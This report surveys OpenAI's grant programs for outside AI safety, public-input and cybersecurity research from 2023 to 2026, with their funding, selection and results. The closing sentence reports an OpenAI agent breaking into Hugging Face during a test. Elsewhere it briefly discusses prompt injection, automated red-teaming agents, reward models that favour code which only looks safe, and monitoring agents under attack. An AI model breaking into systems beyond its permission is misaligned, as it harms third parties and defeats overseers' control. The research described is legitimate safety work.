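# OpenAI's grants for outside safety research since 2023 and what came of them

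## How OpenAI came to fund safety research outside the company

Since 2023 OpenAI, the American organization behind ChatGPT, has offered money, fellowships and free use of its models to people outside the company who study whether AI systems are safe and how they affect their users. The best known offer, the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants of December 2023, came from a research team that OpenAI dissolved five months later. Other programs have paid for work on computer security, public input into the rules for AI, and mental health. Some of the money has gone into funds that OpenAI shares with governments and rival companies.

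### The nonprofit and the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, and most of its activity moved there. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to Telemundo Nebraska's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. By 2024 the nonprofit had one employee.

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes, and OpenAI revised the plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, then announced that she had no objection (Delaware News, *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader*, 2025).

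The nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation since 28 October 2025. The business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. The Foundation also held 26% of the company's shares when the deal closed, a stake worth about $130 billion. The two bodies are less separate than this structure suggests, because all but one of the Foundation's directors at that time also took voting seats on the company's board.

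Company researchers designed the Superalignment grant program, but the nonprofit paid for at least part of it. The nonprofit reported fourteen payments for "Superalignment Research Grant", totaling $4.927 million, in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. Since 2026 the Foundation has also been building its own safety program, AI Resilience, under OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba.

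How much of the Foundation's $130 billion becomes grants, and when, is mostly up to its board. US tax law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, but the rule does not cover public charities. Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity.

### RLHF and the Superalignment team

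Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In 2023 the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several of a model's answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences by scoring answers. They then train the first model to produce answers that score well.

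All of this depends on raters being able to recognize a good answer. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human could reliably tell whether the code was safe to run. A rater who misses a flaw will reward code that looks safe, and training will then favor code that looks safe whether or not it is. The scores may not reveal the problem, because they come from the same judgments that missed the flaw.

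In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than humans, which it called superalignment. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they said they aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on the safety research podcast AXRP.

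Sutskever and Leike did not propose to align a superintelligence directly. They wanted first to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. That first system would itself need aligning, and the plan for this had several parts:

- To train it on tasks that people cannot judge, the team would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems (scalable oversight). It would also study how a model carries over what it learns from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones.
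- To check the result, it would automate the search for bad behavior, and for signs of trouble inside the model (interpretability).
- To test the whole process, it would train some models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether its methods caught the worst cases.

In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem would include giving evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that it was solved. People outside the company therefore mattered to the project from the start, but in July OpenAI invited them only to apply for jobs.

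### Why OpenAI pays outsiders

The December grants extended the same appeal to people who would not leave their jobs for OpenAI, such as professors who might turn part of their laboratory's work to alignment if they had a grant. OpenAI launched the grants with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and stressed recruitment to the field above its other reasons. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI wrote that it was "especially excited to bring new people into the field". This followed from Sutskever and Leike's view that superalignment is fundamentally a machine learning problem, and that a good researcher from another part of machine learning could therefore contribute quickly.

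OpenAI also argued for a wider range of ideas in February 2026, when it promised money to The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Independent teams can try approaches that a company building frontier models has less reason to pursue, and those approaches become more valuable if the company's own methods prove inadequate.

Independent testing became prominent with the OpenAI Foundation. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) listed independent testing and evaluation of models among the things AI Resilience would support. Bret Taylor chairs the Foundation's board, and the Foundation's wealth is largely shares in OpenAI, whose models these testers would examine. The tests could still be valuable, but this makes their terms important, above all who picks the testers and whether they can publish unfavorable results.

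Judging the grants against each of these reasons takes different evidence. Recruitment succeeds if people new to alignment take the money and stay in the field after it runs out, even if their first papers are modest. A program meant to widen the range of ideas would fail if all the papers it funded extended work OpenAI was already doing, even if they were excellent.

### The forms that support takes

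The simplest form is a cash grant to an organization or a person for a described project. When the recipient works at a university, the money normally goes to the university, and how much reaches the laboratory depends partly on whether it is a research contract or a gift. A contract usually requires deliverables and reports, and includes a charge for indirect costs, which the university keeps for buildings and administration. At many American universities that charge adds more than half to the direct cost of a project. A gift has few or no conditions and usually a much smaller charge, but the donor has less right to know what became of the money.

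The Superalignment Fellowship offered graduate students $150,000 each for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

API credits are prepaid use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface. They can be as useful as cash to a researcher who needs to run thousands of queries against a current model, but they cannot pay a salary, and they tie the work to OpenAI's products. A million dollars of credits also costs OpenAI less than a million dollars in cash, because credits are valued at retail prices. Totals that mix cash and credits are therefore hard to interpret.

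OpenAI also pays into pooled funds, where several donors contribute and a separate body chooses the grants. The nonprofit's 2024 tax return lists $1 million to Meridian Prime for the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI and other leading AI companies started in 2023. Paying into a fund gives OpenAI a less direct role in choosing projects. It also adds a step, because the fund must award the money before any researcher receives it.

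### From commitment to output

A grant program goes from announcement to scientific result in four stages: commitment, award, disbursement and output. Follow-through means how far a program gets through these stages and, if the funder promised further rounds, whether they took place.

A commitment is a sum that a funder has publicly said it will give, so the announcement is enough to show that one exists. The wording still matters. In March 2026 Taylor wrote that the OpenAI Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* later called the same sum a "broader commitment". An offer of "up to" some amount sets a maximum but no minimum.

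An award is the decision to fund a named person or project. The best evidence is the funder's list of recipients. Without one, the evidence comes from recipients' own statements on laboratory websites, in university news and on CVs. These are usually reliable about the grants they mention, but they don't show how many others exist.

Disbursement is the actual payment of money or delivery of credits, and here the best public evidence is the annual return that American charities file with the tax authorities. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects the nonprofit's returns from 2016 to 2024. A schedule in the return names each US organization that received more than $5,000 in the year, with the amount and a short purpose. This is much stronger evidence than a press release, since an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury. It has four weaknesses:

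1. It covers only the nonprofit. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the nonprofit reported $2.64 million in grants of its own. It also credited the for-profit entities with more than $15 million in grants and API credits, in a single sentence that names no recipients.
2. It names institutions, not researchers. Cornell University received $150,000 in 2024 for superalignment research, exactly the value of one student fellowship, but the entry gives neither a student nor a project.
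3. It arrives late. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the 2024 return in November 2025.
4. A charity that keeps its books on an accrual basis can enter a grant in the year it becomes bound to pay, which may be earlier than the year the money moves.

Output means papers, software, data and anything else that the funded work produced. Authors usually thank their funders in a paper's acknowledgments, which are the main way to connect a result to a grant. But an acknowledgment doesn't prove that the grant paid for the work. A laboratory with five funders may thank all of them in every paper, including papers it had nearly finished when the money came. Thanks to "OpenAI" with no program name may refer to a large grant or a small allotment of credits, and some authors forget to mention their funders at all.

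A stage may have happened even if evidence of it is missing. OpenAI could have paid a grant in full, for example, without either side mentioning it in public. If a paper's authors thank the Superalignment program, that is good evidence of an award and a payment, even if no list or tax return names them.

### Which programs count

Much of OpenAI's giving goes to causes other than safety research. NextGenAI, a $50 million university consortium that OpenAI announced in March 2025, supports the use of AI in research and teaching. The People-First AI Fund gives unrestricted grants to American community groups. It distributed its first $50 million in two waves and a second $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes recipients such as a legal aid office in California and a jazz workshop in Nashville.

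*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced the Foundation's largest promise, $25 billion for health and AI resilience together, without specifying how much would go to each. Even resilience is broader than AI safety research, because it includes preparation for natural disease outbreaks.

The nonprofit gave a much larger share of its grant money to safety in 2024. Of the $7.61 million in grants it reported, about $6.26 million went to the Superalignment grants, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The rest went to areas such as education, farming and economic opportunity.

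The table gives the safety programs by date of announcement, including those on security and social effects.

| Program | Announced | Announced sum |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs to AI | May 2023 | $1 million |
| Cybersecurity Grant Program | June 2023 | $1 million |
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | More than $10 million, from all donors |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million |
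| Research into Agentic AI Systems | December 2023 | $10,000 to $100,000 per grant |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI Resilience | October 2025 | Part of $25 billion shared with health |
| AI and mental health research grants | December 2025 | Up to $2 million |
| EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant | January 2026 | €500,000 |
| Cybersecurity Grant Program, expansion | February 2026 | $10 million in API credits |
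| The Alignment Project | February 2026 | $7.5 million, OpenAI's share |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | April 2026 | No total given |

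## Two small programs of 2023: public input into AI rules, and the safety of AI agents

The first of these programs dealt with whose values a model should follow. RLHF doesn't settle that question, because the company chooses the raters. In early May 2023, seven OpenAI employees, including Zaremba, met Colin Megill, a co-founder of the online platform Polis, to ask for help, according to Perrigo in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*. People on Polis post short statements about an issue and vote on one another's, and software picks out the statements with broad agreement. Altman had high hopes for such methods, telling Perrigo that November, "AI can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences."

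### Ten grants of $100,000

On 25 May the OpenAI nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public decide, within the law, what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) suggested questions such as when a chatbot should offer emotional support, whether it should give medical or legal advice, and whom an image generator should draw when a user asks for "a CEO". OpenAI cared more about the methods than the answers, and the results would not bind it, "at least for now". It defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and then decide transparently.

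Anyone could apply, with or without a background in AI. Winners had to test a prototype on at least 500 people, publish a report by 20 October and release their code under an open-source license. OpenAI planned to notify them on 14 July, which left them 14 weeks for the work.

The call listed eight review factors. Some concerned fairness, such as whether a process would include people from different backgrounds, give minority opinions a real hearing and moderate discussion without bias. Others were practical, such as whether it would withstand trolls and fake accounts, work online at large scale, produce information someone could act on, and be easy to understand and trust. OpenAI also wanted applicants to measure how well their methods worked.

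OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and funded about one in a hundred, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance selected the teams. OpenAI wrote that far more than ten teams had qualified, and that the committee chose teams to get a mix of backgrounds and approaches.

| Team | Organization | What it tested |
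|---|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | University of Washington | Judgments on specific example requests in place of general principles |
| Collective Dialogues | Remesh | Policies that win support across political groups |
| Deliberation at Scale | Common Ground, later Dembrane | Small group video calls with an AI facilitator |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Meaning Alignment Institute | Chatbot interviews that map people's values |
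| Aligned | Energize AI | Guidelines rated in the manner of Twitter's Community Notes |
| Generative Social Choice | Harvard University | Reducing many written opinions to a short, representative list |
| Inclusive.AI | University of Illinois | Voting methods for disabled people and people in the Global South |
| Making AI Transparent and Accountable | Rappler, a Philippine news site | Linked focus groups online and in person |
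| Ubuntu-AI | University of Michigan | Paying African artists whose work trains AI |
| Recursive Public | vTaiwan and Chatham House | Repeated rounds of discussion, with AI grouping related statements |

The public record for this program is unusually complete. In its code repository, OpenAI (2023) named the members of all ten teams and linked to a public report from each. OpenAI also made as many awards as it had promised, at the promised size.

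### How opinions became rules

The Case Law team started from a weakness in general principles, which is that people can agree on one and still disagree about what it requires. Kevin Feng, a doctoral student on the team, explained its alternative in a recorded talk, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). The team applied it to requests for legal advice:

1. The team collected 33 "seed cases". Some were real questions from a legal advice forum on Reddit, and an attorney on the team wrote the others.
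2. Twenty legal experts, in six groups, read a language model's answers to these cases and wrote down what mattered in judging them. If a user wants to remove a guest who won't leave an apartment, for example, it matters which state the user lives in and whether the guest has been violent.
3. A language model rewrote the seed cases along these dimensions, so that one question about an unwanted guest became many, each with different facts.
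4. Participants could then choose the best answer to each version, which would gradually build up a collection of judged cases.

Someone writing a rule can test drafts against the collection. Feng's example was a rule that a model should consider "both sides" of political controversies. It fails when a Canadian user asks how the Green Party's climate policy compares with three other parties' policies, so the writer has to revise it. Developers could also train a model on the judged cases, or let it look up similar ones before answering. In April 2024 Feng still described these as things the team might do.

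Collective Dialogues stayed closer to Polis. Participants wrote statements, voted on other people's and chose between pairs of them. Software then estimated how much support each statement had within each subgroup, such as Democrats or Republicans, and looked for statements that all the subgroups liked. AI turned the results into draft policy clauses, experts edited the selection, and participants could vote on the final policy. Every guideline the process produced with American participants, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. That is high for a subject as divisive as vaccines, but because the method searches for points of agreement, the figure is a poor measure of how much disagreement the final policy left out.

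The Democratic Fine-Tuning team tried to identify the values behind people's political positions. Its chatbot presented a hard case, such as a girl from a Christian family who is considering an abortion and asks for advice. It asked the participant what the AI should do, kept asking why, and condensed the answers into a "value card". Participants compared cards, and the team combined their comparisons into a "moral graph" that shows how the values relate to one another. A developer could use the graph to fine-tune a model. The team was still trying to do this in April 2024.

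Moats and Ganguly (2024) argue in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* that values people can agree on may be less useful. American conservatives and liberals might all accept that the wisdom of elders is important, but it is unclear what a chatbot should then do differently. The Case Law method avoids this problem because it starts with the chatbot's answers, but it is hard to generate enough sensible cases and to decide what to do when people disagree about them.

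### What worked and what failed

In January 2024 OpenAI reported that AI had been useful in nearly all the projects, for instance in transcribing speech and summarizing opinions. Two teams found that taking part in a discussion made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. People tended to trust the Collective Dialogues process when it combined AI with human steps, such as expert editing or a final vote. The Inclusive.AI team let participants spread voting tokens over several statements to show how strongly they felt, and found that people considered such methods fairer.

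Recruitment was a serious problem. Some teams recruited participants online who were more optimistic about AI than average, and optimists were also more enthusiastic about how models behaved. People recruited this way will tend to approve of whatever the models already do. Most teams struggled to reach people with little access to technology, and the tools worked less well for some of the people they did reach. Rappler's team had trouble transcribing discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, because speech recognition software such as OpenAI's Whisper handles some languages much better than others.

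Many teams also found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next, so a rule based on a single vote might lack majority support a week later. OpenAI concluded that a good process should reach people's more stable values and also detect real changes of view. Majority voting also caused problems. In every Collective Dialogues session, a few people thought it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority outvoted them.

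OpenAI wrote this review of its own program, so Moats and Ganguly's conversations with members of six teams are a helpful check. Most of these people were happy with the experience and said that OpenAI had not tried to steer their work after funding them. But many had the impression that OpenAI was not very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan. These impressions came mostly from people who spoke anonymously, and they do not establish what OpenAI did with the reports internally.

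Moats and Ganguly's criticism of the call itself is easier to check. OpenAI asked for methods that could run online with at least 500 people, and gave as an example a system much like Polis. Most of the teams built variations on Polis. One team told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI preferred statements about what an AI should or should not do, though participants could just as well have described problems they had with AI. The main exception was Ubuntu-AI, which worked with a particular community and addressed who owns and profits from the data. The program brought in new people, but its terms limited the ideas they tried.

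### The Collective Alignment team

Along with the review, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it in the behavior of models, and to run pilots using the grantees' prototypes. The team started with two members, researcher Tyna Eloundou and product manager Teddy Lee, who hoped to hire two more, according to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* Lee suggested that OpenAI could use Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that Altman founded, to make sure only humans voted, though Malay Mail (2024) reported that the team had no concrete plans to do so.

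By April the team was working on how chatbots should respond to questions about mental health. In OpenAI's forum talk, Lee described a process in which experts reviewed seed cases and decided which dimensions mattered. Members of the public then looked at the cases, proposed values and outcomes, and voted on one another's proposals. The experts then drafted specific model behavior to match what the public wanted. The seed cases and dimensions come from the Case Law project, and Lee said the team was building on its ideas. This is the best evidence that OpenAI used a funded method in its own work, though it doesn't show that the work changed a model.

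OpenAI's later public-input work concerned the Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) described a full study. In the full study, about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

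The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To turn these disagreements into proposed changes, OpenAI had a researcher read the responses and suggest some, and had a reasoning model search for others automatically. The researcher picked up subtler points, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method could handle far more responses. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some for the next version of the Spec, and deferred or rejected others.

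Public input therefore did reach OpenAI's rules, but the link to the 2023 grants is weak. Judging specific answers resembles the Case Law method, and asking for reasons resembles the value cards. Yet OpenAI credited none of the grantees, and ordinary RLHF also uses rankings of a model's answers. The study also lacked much of what made the earlier projects democratic, since participants didn't deliberate together or vote on one another's ideas, and OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with them. By OpenAI's own 2023 definition, the study was closer to a survey than to a democratic process.

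In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later released a dataset of the participants' criteria for 986 prompts. They tested it by scoring new answers against the criteria and asking 982 people to rank the answers. People preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The criteria can show why people prefer an answer, which was also the aim of the value cards, but Hitzig and colleagues offer them as a way to study models, not as rules.

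It is unclear whether Collective Alignment still exists as a team. OpenAI called it a "research effort" in an August 2025 study, listing Eloundou first among the contributors and not crediting Lee. At a forum event a couple of years after the grants, a host from OpenAI said Eloundou's recent work included leading safety evaluations. OpenAI still says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment.

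Some grantees have continued their work without it. Common Ground and the Meaning Alignment Institute applied their methods to subjects other than AI. Members of three teams helped write *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024), which proposes milestones for judging how democratic an organization's decisions about AI are.

### Grants for research on AI agents

On 14 December 2023 OpenAI opened a grant program for research on agents, AI systems that pursue complex goals with little direct supervision. According to OpenAI's *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), each grant would be worth $10,000 to $100,000 and fund a project of three to eight months, and OpenAI might add API credits or ChatGPT subscriptions. Applications closed on 20 January 2024.

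The program accompanied a white paper by OpenAI staff, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues' *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, which proposed an initial set of practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. The paper also set out what remained unknown about each practice, and the grants were meant to help fill those gaps. The call listed seven:

- **Checking suitability.** How can a developer tell whether an agent is reliable enough for a task, especially where mistakes are dangerous?
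- **Limiting actions and requiring approval.** Which actions should wait for a person's consent, and what does that person need to know first?
- **Setting default behavior.** What should an agent do or assume when nobody has given it instructions on the point?
- **Making activity legible.** Does the reasoning that an agent displays match the reasoning it actually used?
- **Monitoring automatically.** How can software watch over agents reliably, even when someone attacks the monitoring system?
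- **Attributing actions.** How can other people verify an agent's identity?
- **Keeping the ability to interrupt.** How can a user safely stop an agent that is halfway through a series of actions?

OpenAI also invited work on wider effects, including job losses, pressure on companies to adopt agents too quickly, and failures that affect many agents at once. It particularly wanted results that could influence agent development within about a year.

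The agent grants were separate from the Superalignment Fast Grants, which OpenAI launched the same week. The agent program had its own range of awards and its own application page, which doesn't mention Superalignment. *OpenAI research grants*, a notice to researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, also listed the two programs separately, with deadlines on 20 January and 18 February. There is no reason to count money for agent research toward the $10 million for Superalignment.

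It is unknown how much money that was. OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants on 9 February 2024, subject to compliance checks. According to both the program's page and the white paper's page, the program has closed, but neither page lists the recipients, gives the number of awards or their total, or links to any resulting research. Unlike the public-input grants, the call did not require recipients to publish a report or release their code, so a completed project could easily have left no visible connection to the program.

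## The Cybersecurity Grant Program from 2023 to 2026: money, selection and projects

OpenAI has published more about its cybersecurity grants than about its grants for agent research, though much less than about the ten public-input teams. It opened the Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023 with $1 million and no closing date, and was still inviting applications in late 2026. The program began by funding small research projects, but most of its announced money now consists of credits for established security teams.

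### The offer of June 2023

In its launch announcement, OpenAI argued that defenders also have an advantage because they can coordinate toward a shared goal. It was responding to security specialists, who often say that a defender has to be right every time and an attacker only once. OpenAI wanted defenders to get the newest AI capabilities before attackers did, better ways to measure what models can do in cybersecurity, and a more informed debate about the subject.

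OpenAI suggested 16 kinds of project. Nearly all would use AI to protect other software, for example by finding flaws in source code, patching them automatically or building decoys to trap intruders. The only one mainly about protecting AI systems themselves was confidential computing on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models.

OpenAI gave grants in multiples of $10,000, as cash, API credits or an equivalent. It strongly preferred practical tools and methods and would not consider offensive projects, meaning work on ways to attack systems. Applicants had to intend their results for "maximal public benefit and sharing", and OpenAI gave priority to those with a clear plan for this.

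Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), recipients could spend a grant only on the approved project and related activities. They could not sell credits, transfer them or exchange them for cash. Applicants also had to disclose earlier research and current projects related to their proposal, including any university program or outside funding behind them. From these disclosures, OpenAI would have known whether it was starting a project or adding to one already under way. The disclosures aren't public, which makes it harder for others to judge how much difference a grant made.

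Grantees had to intend to share their results, but unlike the public-input program, the Cybersecurity Grant Program set no date for publishing them and required no final report.

Legal notices under the terms go to OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which is part of the business, so these grants probably don't appear in the nonprofit's tax returns. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a listing for grant seekers, shows the program beside figures from the nonprofit's 2024 return, but its examples from that return are all Superalignment grants or the payment to the AI Safety Fund.

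### The projects OpenAI named in 2024

A year after the launch, OpenAI had received more than 600 applications. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes eight of the projects the company had supported.

| Recipient | Institution | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| David Wagner's lab | University of California, Berkeley | Defend language models against prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains hidden instructions |
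| Albert Heinle | Coguard, a company | Use AI to find badly configured software |
| Mithril Security | Mithril Security, a company | Let users send data to an AI provider without exposing it even to administrators |
| Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro | None (individual grant) | Teach students, journalists and investigators to use language models |
| Adam Breuer's lab | Dartmouth College | Stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data |
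| Saad Ullah, Gianluca Stringhini and Ayse Coskun | Boston University | Make language models better at finding and fixing flaws in code |
| Alvaro Cardenas's group | University of California, Santa Cruz | Design agents that respond to network intruders on their own |
| Stephen Moskal, Erik Hemberg and Una-May O'Reilly | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Automate red-teaming, in which testers imitate attackers |

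Three of the eight projects, at Berkeley, Dartmouth and Mithril, were about protecting AI systems, a much larger share than in the original list of ideas. Breuer's lab, for instance, was working on a way to keep attackers from extracting training data without the usual loss of accuracy or slower training.

The MIT project shows how hard it is to exclude offensive work. The researchers had a language model repeatedly plan an action, carry it out and report the result, as an attacker might. They also tested agents in capture-the-flag contests, where players look for vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. Defenders need such tests to find their weaknesses, but an agent that performs them well could also help an attacker.

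OpenAI had also given many security workers free ChatGPT Plus accounts. It planned to also offer ChatGPT's versions for teams and large organizations, starting with Uganda's research and education network. It didn't say whether any of this came out of the $1 million.

### 28 grants from more than 1,000 applications

By March 2025 OpenAI had reviewed over a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). The acceptance rate was therefore below 2.8%, nearly three times the rate for the public-input grants, though those were worth $100,000 each. If OpenAI had spent exactly $1 million on the 28 projects, the average grant would have been about $36,000.

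Neither figure shows what OpenAI paid. In the acceptance rate, a project that received $10,000 in credits counts as much as one that received $200,000 in cash. The average is correct only if OpenAI spent the whole fund and no more, which it has never confirmed. If it kept to multiples of $10,000, the 28 grants totaled at least $280,000. The total could be anywhere from that to $1 million, or higher if OpenAI added to the fund. Some recipients may also have left credits unused.

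The same announcement set five priorities for new applications:

- finding and patching software vulnerabilities with AI
- keeping models from exposing private training data
- detecting and responding to skilled attackers who stay in a network for a long time
- making AI work more accurately and reliably with existing security tools
- making AI agents more resistant to attack

The second and fifth are about the security of AI itself, which brought the call closer to the work OpenAI was already funding.

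OpenAI also introduced microgrants, small awards of API credits that let researchers quickly build a prototype or try an experiment. They suit a program with so many applicants because a few weeks of testing can show whether an idea deserves a full grant. OpenAI has not said how many microgrants it made or how large they were.

### Credits for established security teams

The program changed more on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits, ten times the original fund. In a note dated the same day and reproduced by Grantable, OpenAI said the program would now focus on "large-scale deployment of our models". In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was looking for teams with a proven record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open source software and critical infrastructure. In 2023 it had asked for promising ideas without mentioning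 a track record.

The money accompanied Trusted Access for Cyber, a new system for deciding who may use OpenAI's models for sensitive security work. Owners and attackers may both ask a model to find vulnerabilities in code, and a model that refuses such requests will obstruct both. The system therefore checks who users are and gives approved defenders more permissive models.

In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced the first four recipients. Socket and Semgrep work on the security of the outside code that developers build into their programs, and Calif and Trail of Bits search for vulnerabilities. All four are companies, whereas five of the eight projects OpenAI named in 2024 were at universities.

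Socket uses OpenAI's models to scan every new package published to the main public code registries. Gooding (2026) writes in *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program* that this lets Socket catch malicious code within minutes. Many people who depend on open source software benefit from that. But Gooding adds that Socket was investing in this approach before OpenAI's programs existed, so the grant's credits extend an existing commercial service rather than fund a new research project.

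Researchers could still apply in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* asked whether they wanted "a full research grant or just API credits", and again ruled out offensive projects. Applicants had to explain how they would share their results and what they could do with different amounts of money, and to accept that OpenAI might independently develop or fund a similar or identical idea. OpenAI wrote that it had received thousands of applications in earlier rounds and could not answer all of them. In November 2026, the April announcement still included its invitation to apply. It is less clear whether OpenAI still awards cash, since the only new funding it has announced since 2023 is in credits.

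### The $1 billion pledge

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI pledged a much larger sum, $1 billion, to bring Daybreak to organizations that protect essential services. Daybreak is a set of AI security tools for approved defenders. OpenAI unveiled it in May and divided it into two tiers in August, according to Coker's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (2026). Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's ordinary models, and Daybreak Red gives selected organizations specialized ones for riskier work.

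OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open source software maintainers. It starts in the United States. OpenAI had earlier offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and other help after attacks on American water systems.

It is unclear what the $1 billion covers. In its summary of the pledge, OpenAI includes training, technical support and partnerships in the sum. Further down, it describes the $1 billion as subsidized access alone and says it wants defenders to use it within six months, or by about March 2027. Subsidized access is also not necessarily free. A week after the pledge, OpenAI offered Daybreak Blue to every verified government body at half the standard commercial price, but did not make clear whether such discounts would count toward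 the $1 billion.

In October OpenAI was still advertising the $1 billion in credits on its *Daybreak* page. Organizations apply through a separate form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, where OpenAI warns that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access. The pledge pays for defenders to check and repair their own systems, so it is not another round of the grant program and doesn't belong in a total of OpenAI's grants for safety research.

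### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI does not appear to have published a full list of the 28 projects it had funded by March 2025. If the eight from 2024 are among them, it has left 20 unnamed. It has not said how much any of the eight received, or how much went to any of the four companies it named in 2026. Gooding, writing for Socket, mentions the $10 million total but not Socket's share.

All participants agreed to let OpenAI publicize their name, project title and website, and a short description of their work. OpenAI could have published a normal list of grants, leaving out only the amounts, without asking anyone again, so privacy does little to explain why it didn't.

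Other funders disclose more about their grants than OpenAI does. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, announced that it had recommended $1,721,079 over two years for a University of Maryland project, led by Yizheng Chen, to measure the cybersecurity abilities of language models. This was also one of OpenAI's aims in 2023, but its entire original fund was smaller than this grant.

The missing names make it hard to judge the program's results. Readers can look up what Wagner's or Breuer's lab published after 2023, but they can trace the other 20 projects only if the researchers thanked OpenAI. The eight projects OpenAI highlighted may also be better than the rest.

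### What credits are worth

Credits cost OpenAI less to supply than their retail price, but it doesn't publish how much less. Suppose, for illustration, that model use priced at $100 costs $40 to supply. The $10 million commitment of 2026 would then cost OpenAI $4 million if recipients used all of it. The cost would be higher if OpenAI were short of computing power and had to turn away paying customers to serve recipients, and lower if some credits went unused.

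Credits can still be valuable to a company like Socket, which runs models on a constant stream of new code and might otherwise have paid full price. Each dollar of credit would then save Socket a dollar, which is more than the credit costs OpenAI.

Credits are worth much less for other work. A laboratory can't pay a doctoral student with them, and the terms don't allow it to sell them. Breuer's project concerned how developers train neural networks, which requires computing hardware more than access to a finished model. Someone testing a defense against prompt injection will want to try it on models from several companies, but OpenAI's credits can only be used on its own models. For most university laboratories, $100,000 in cash is therefore better than $100,000 in credits.

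Credits also benefit OpenAI. Recipients build their tools around its models and may become paying customers when the credits run out. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that the defenders in its programs would help it learn from real use and improve its safety systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made the $1 billion pledge, and was under scrutiny because one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July.

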